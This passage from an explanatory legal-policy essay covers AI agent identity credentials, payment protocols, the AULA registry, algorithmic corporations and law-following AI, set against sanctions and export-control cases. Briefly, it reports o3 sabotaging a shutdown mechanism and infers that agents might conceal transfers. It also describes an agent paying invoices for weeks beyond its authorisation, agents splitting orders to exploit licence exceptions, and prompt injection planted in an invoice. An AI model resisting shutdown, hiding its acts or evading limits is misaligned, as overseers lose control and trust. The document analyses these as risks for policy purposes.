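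The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk on November 10. The demonstration project was still only planned at that point. NIST staff have also begun a series of blog posts on the subject. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), from August, argues for strong identity foundations, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), from October, sets out design principles. Private companies can generally ignore NIST's guidance, so the online retailer would not have to use a finished design, though OFAC might eventually treat its use as a sign of good controls.

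*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also includes traceable identity among its principles for agents. It recommends credentials that expire, cover only specific acts and can't be passed on by the agent. Deployers would have to reconfirm a credential when the underlying model changes. The paper also recommends that organisations decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the session in which its user authorised it, as the retailer's agent did when it paid invoices for ten weeks after one instruction.

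### Payment protocols

Companies have already released credential systems for payments, where mistakes cost them money. As announced in September 2025, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authority in signed "mandates". One mandate can set limits for purchases the agent makes while the user is away. Another records the user's approval of a specific basket and price, and a third lets the bank or card network see that an agent took part. If the user later disputes a purchase, the mandates show what they approved.

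Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which followed in October 2025, addresses a different problem. Merchants block many bots, but some of those bots now shop for customers. Under the protocol, an agent signs its web requests, and the merchant checks the signature against a directory of approved agents. This helps the merchant tell a shopping agent from a malicious bot, but gives it little information about the limits the shopper set.

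Coinbase's x402 protocol, from the same year, requires much less information. A server answers a request with a price and a wallet address. The agent signs a stablecoin payment and repeats the request, and the server delivers once the payment is verified. Neither side needs an account or has to give a name. The signature proves only that somebody with the wallet's key authorised the payment, so investigators can link the payment to a wallet but must still find the person.

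Enzer and colleagues say standards of this kind are spreading rapidly. The standards are already in use, and Cloudflare has announced its own agent wallets for x402. Coinbase has advertised sanctions checks in the payment service it runs for x402, but the protocol lets sellers use a different service or none.

The method of payment may therefore affect sanctions risk more than the agent's credential does. To accept cards, the photo editor would have needed an account with a bank or payment company, which would normally have checked the editor's identity first. A stablecoin wallet requires no such check. A signed mandate added to the stablecoin payment would prove that the retailer meant to pay, but would reveal nothing about the supplier.

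### The AULA registry

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that technical credentials leave a "legal attribution gap". A credential can show that a computer system authorised an agent, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether the person who granted the authority had the power to do so. For example, an intern with the right password could issue a valid token without having that power.

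The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a proposal published in November 2026, would give AI systems and data assets entries in a registry. Each AI system's entry would tie it to one or more identified legal persons. "Smart legal instruments", which software can evaluate while the agent is working, would govern what each registered system or asset may be used for. An instrument could include a clause that brings in the legislation in force at the moment of the act. Whoever holds the authority could also revoke it, which the paper calls a legal kill switch.

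Of these schemes, only this one would give the drawing its own legal record. An engineer could register the file with a term forbidding transfers to China without a licence, and the agent's software would encounter the term before attaching the file. The term would stay in the registry even if another agent redrew the part and left off the notice, but somebody would have to link the new file to the old entry.

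AULA is still a design. Blycha and colleagues list legislation, a formal threat model and practical tests among the open matters, so there is no evidence yet that software could evaluate legal terms reliably across many companies. An engineer would also have to classify the drawing correctly before registering it, a step the Ohio firm's agent skipped.

### The payments and the drawing with a credential

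Suppose both deployers had used the delegation tokens that South and colleagues describe. The online retailer's finance director signs a token that lets the agent pay invoices for completed photo editing, up to $1,000 each, until the end of the quarter. The wallet provider checks the token before every payment. All 400 payments pass because each is for $500 and matches an invoice.

The token would make OFAC's work easier because it identifies the agent as the retailer's, acting on the finance director's authority. The retailer could then hardly argue that the payments were somebody else's. The token might help the finance director personally, since the record would document her approval of payments for photo editing and contain no sign that she knew who owned the wallet.

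A token with a total limit of $10,000 would have stopped the agent after 20 payments. A token that required the wallet provider to refuse any address on OFAC's list would have stopped the first payment, but that requirement would just add the deployer's ordinary screening to the token.

In the drawing case, the procurement manager signs a token that lets the agent read the design folder and write to suppliers until Friday. The shop in Shenzhen doesn't check the token, because email has no step for verifying the sender's authority and the shop wants the drawing. Any useful check has to happen at the firm, when the agent opens the folder or attaches the file.

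The token would at least make the agent's authority clearer. If it covered messages but not attachments, the firm could prove that the agent had gone beyond its permission. That proof wouldn't protect the firm from a civil penalty, for the same reasons a written ban wouldn't.

| Question | The payments | The drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Whose agent acted? | The retailer's | The engineering firm's |
| Who authorised it? | The finance director | The procurement manager |
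| Did it stay within its limits? | Yes | Depends on whether the token covers attachments |
| Who received the transfer? | A wallet and a trading name | An email address and perhaps a company name |
| Who owns the recipient? | Not settled | Not settled |
| Which nationalities will see the file? | Not relevant | Not settled |
| What will the recipient use it for? | Not relevant | Not settled |
| Does the item need a licence? | Not relevant | Not settled |

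A credential from the recipient could also settle some of the remaining questions. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, a standard that lets a holder prove one fact without disclosing the rest. An engineer at an American machine shop could in principle prove they are a US person without giving a name or birthplace. This would be useful for deemed exports, because careless questions about citizenship can lead to discrimination claims. But someone trustworthy would first have to check the engineer's papers and issue the credential.

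Ownership is harder to verify, because a company's credential could show where it is incorporated without revealing its real owner. A credential for end use would be little more than a signed promise, because the Shenzhen shop can decide next year to pass the drawing to a missile factory. Classification depends on the part and the Commerce Department's list, not on who the parties are, so even a perfectly identified agent can misjudge it.

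A genuine credential also doesn't show whether an agent has been hijacked. If an attacker hides instructions in an invoice, the retailer's agent still has its credential, and the payment looks authorised. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could read the agent's history, look for planted instructions and add a certificate to the agent's ID. For the engineering firm, this review could itself cause a restricted transfer, because the history would include the controlled drawing and the certifier might employ foreign staff.

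### Privacy, borrowed credentials and control of the registry

An identity provider that approves every login can see which services an agent uses and when. South and colleagues recognise that this could make the provider a single point of surveillance. Chan and colleagues add that a user's pattern of activity can identify them even if the ID contains no name, and that a government could force a company to reveal who is behind an ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. For example, an attacker who recognised a defence supplier's agent would know that its design folder was worth trying to steal.

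Arbel and colleagues propose the credit card approach. A shop learns that the card is valid, while only the bank knows the holder's identity and discloses it when the law requires. This keeps a deployer's identity from its counterparties, but it leaves the issuer holding a valuable database of identities. Export and sanctions law already makes companies keep records for years, so a deployer can't expect much secrecy from BIS or OFAC. It has a much better reason to hide its suppliers from competitors.

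The problem of forged agent IDs is partly solved. Encryption protects an ID in transit, and a digital signature shows who issued it, but it is harder to stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a cryptographic key proves neither who is operating an agent nor that its code is unchanged. Its prototype adds a biometric check of the operator and a mathematical proof that a particular program ran. These additions would make substitution much harder, but they would not show that the program behaved sensibly.

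People can also lend their credentials or use them to buy something for somebody else, which Chan and colleagues compare to adults buying alcohol for minors. Sanctions evaders already use front companies in this way, and a valid agent credential might make a front company look more respectable. If OFAC treated credentials as conclusive, an innocent retailer whose credential was stolen would have to prove that it hadn't made the payment. Chan and colleagues sensibly advise against treating an ID as the only evidence.

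The agents most likely to cause trouble may never join an ID scheme. The camera maker runs an open model on its own servers, so no outside company would issue an ID for it. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service for users who run their own models, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. But a person who wants to pay a blocked supplier has no reason to apply for an ID.

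Arbel and colleagues propose duties on both sides of a transaction because they think some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. An agent taking economically significant actions would have to present credentials, and a business dealing with it would have to check them or share the agent's liability. A lighter version would apply only in fields such as finance and healthcare. The duty to check seems workable for payments, because wallet providers and banks already answer to regulators. It wouldn't stop the transfer of the drawing, because a machine shop in Shenzhen has little reason to obey an American rule about checking credentials.

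Who should keep the records is also disputed. Private certificate authorities vouch for most websites, and browser makers decide which authorities to trust. Arbel and colleagues prefer a public registry at state or federal level, with countries recognising one another's registrations. Blycha and colleagues also want government to have a role in an independent registry, but leave its governance as an open question.

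International recognition would be weakest where export controls and sanctions matter most. Iran and Russia are unlikely to share honest ownership records with Washington. An American registry would probably need OFAC's permission to serve a blocked person, because registration is a service. A valid registration would then be some evidence that the holder isn't blocked, but the requirement could also shut out people who have done nothing wrong, such as an Iranian student who isn't on any list but lives in a comprehensively sanctioned country. A government that controls the registry could also disable a company's agents. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models after Commerce's June letter shows how quickly an official order can cut off customers even without that power.

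### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues think that penalising humans will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. If a Walmart employee murdered someone and the law could punish only Walmart, the company might improve its hiring, but the employee, who was best placed to prevent the killing, would have had no legal reason to refrain. They see the same problem when a careful user's agent does harm that the user couldn't reasonably have predicted.

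One proposal is a new kind of company called an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its owners, and the managing AI would hold a cryptographic key that lets it act for the company. The managing AI could give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with the A-corp could check these permissions against the registry, and a transaction outside them would fail, as a card payment over the limit does.

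The A-corp supplies thin identity through its registered owners, while thick identity is supposed to emerge from competition. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, and the A-corp holds both. Its managers therefore have a reason to share control only with AIs that pursue the same goals. Badly run A-corps will lose their resources and close, and the survivors should behave like single actors that avoid fines to protect their resources.

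This argument requires only that an agent act to protect its ability to reach its goal, not that it feel fear. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. That suggests that some models act to keep themselves running, but also that an agent facing a penalty might try to conceal the transfer.

Some features of the A-corp would suit export controls well. BIS could give an A-corp its own licence or ban it from exporting, and other companies' software could check for a ban instantly. The A-corp also couldn't claim that a subordinate agent had exceeded its authority, because any act under the A-corp's certificate would count as the A-corp's own.

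The proposal's converse rule, that an A-corp has legally done nothing unless its certificate accompanies the act, is a problem for restricted transfers. The rule makes sense for contracts, where the other side can insist on seeing a certificate. But an A-corp's agent could email the drawing to Shenzhen without one, and the A-corp would not legally have acted. Any statute creating A-corps would need an exception for restricted transfers, or at least a rule that makes the owner liable.

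Limited liability raises a similar difficulty. Arbel and colleagues would generally limit the losses of an A-corp's owners to what they invested. Suppose the retailer puts $10,000 into an A-corp, which repeatedly pays the blocked photo editor. A $400,000 penalty against the A-corp would recover only what it had left. The retailer would probably still be liable, though, because sanctions law forbids indirect dealings, and the EAR rule on delegation supports the same conclusion for exports. Arbel and colleagues also accept that courts could pursue the owners of an A-corp with too little money, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

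No legislature appears to have created an A-corp. The closest laws, in Wyoming and Tennessee, recognise organisations that use software to make collective decisions. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human.

### Law-following AI

A fine for sending a restricted drawing to China comes only after the drawing has arrived. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for agents that would refuse to send it. Under this proposal, the law would give AI agents duties about as broad as people's and require agents in high-stakes settings to be designed to obey them. Such an agent would be loyal to its user only within the law. The paper calls an agent without that limit an "AI henchman".

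*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent analysis, explains that the proposal relies on agency law's assumption that human agents have their own obligation to obey the law. An employer who orders a clerk to pay a blocked supplier has to consider that the clerk may refuse or report the order. Software that does whatever it is told removes that check on the employer.

Earlier scholars assumed that engineers would have to translate each statute into code, which is impractical for laws full of general terms. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that current models can already reason about laws written in ordinary language and use search tools, and that future agents should also be able to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. They see their proposal as a complement to liability and think it most valuable where liability is weak. Their main example is government,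 because officials often have immunity from lawsuits.

Commercial exporters don't have that immunity and already face strict liability, so a law-following agent would mainly help them avoid violations they have good reason to avoid. It would matter more for a deployer that wanted to break the law or couldn't pay a fine.

Sanctions rules suit this approach in one way. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to software, but the ban on paying a blocked person doesn't depend on intent in civil cases. An agent can obey it by checking the payee.

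Licensing is much harder. The agent may not be able to tell from the drawing alone whether it is controlled, and may not know whether the company already holds a licence. In the publication case, the law is uncertain, because posting the module may have ended the controls on it. A law-following agent can't reliably obey a rule whose meaning lawyers dispute. It could consult a lawyer, as O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to do. That would help, but a human would again be making the decision.

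Even an accurate agent could cause a lot of disruption. Suppose 100 of a firm's 100,000 emails are restricted transfers, and its agent stops 99 of them. If it also stops 2% of the lawful emails, it blocks 1,998 of those, or about 20 for every real violation. Staff who see mostly false alarms will probably start to approve everything. The firm could loosen the agent's standard, but each extra restricted transfer that gets through is a civil violation.

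Obeying the letter of the law may also not be enough. In the same paper, Kolt and colleagues point out that acts that are harmless when a person does them can become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. An agent might split one large order into many small ones to use a licence exception for low-value shipments. The EAR forbid this, but a capable agent could search for other workarounds that the drafters never considered.

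The debate is at the stage of research agendas and workshops. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records discussions among more than 40 scholars and doesn't claim a consensus. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, leading AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. Those instructions are company policy, which the companies can change and BIS cannot enforce.

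### Whether software should have legal duties

Both the A-corp and law-following AI conflict with a view that Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, set out in 2015. As Arbel and colleagues quote him, the key question is how to allocate rights and duties "among human beings" when robots and AI cause benefits or injuries. On this view, a duty placed on software is at best an indirect way of regulating the people behind it.

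Existing restricted-transfer law is consistent with Balkin's view, since BIS can't charge software with a violation. Kolt (2026) thinks formal status will matter less in practice. When an agent scrapes a website or agrees to a contract, its behaviour will either comply with the law or not, and in that sense agents become "de facto" subjects of law without being persons. This is a fair description, but it doesn't settle whom a court should penalise.

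O'Keefe and colleagues accept that duties for software would be a significant change, and compare it to the invention of the corporation. The comparison fits the A-corp better than their own proposal, because a court can take a corporation's assets but could take nothing from an agent that has duties and no property. The duty would have to work through the people who design and deploy the agent, which makes the proposal quite similar to Balkin's.

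Pope Leo XIV raised a moral version of the objection on October 30, 2026, when he warned AI scientists that rights or legal personhood for AI systems could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. Arbel and colleagues could answer that an A-corp's owners would appear in a public registry, which makes them easier to find than the owners of many ordinary companies. The warning is stronger against limited liability, because identifying the responsible human in a registry is of little use to OFAC if that person owes nothing beyond a small investment.

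Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, as well as to things such as land, water or animals. These laws may not block an A-corp, because the legal person would be the company and the AI would only manage it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further. It would bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company managers, and would hold owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. Under that bill, the Ohio engineering firm couldn't hand its purchasing to an A-corp registered in the state.

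Under any of these laws, a legislature could still require developers to build agents that refuse certain transfers. The duty would fall on the developer, which is already a legal person. Congress could start with a narrow rule, such as requiring payment agents to refuse transfers involving any wallet on OFAC's sanctions list, since the agent would need no legal judgment to follow it.
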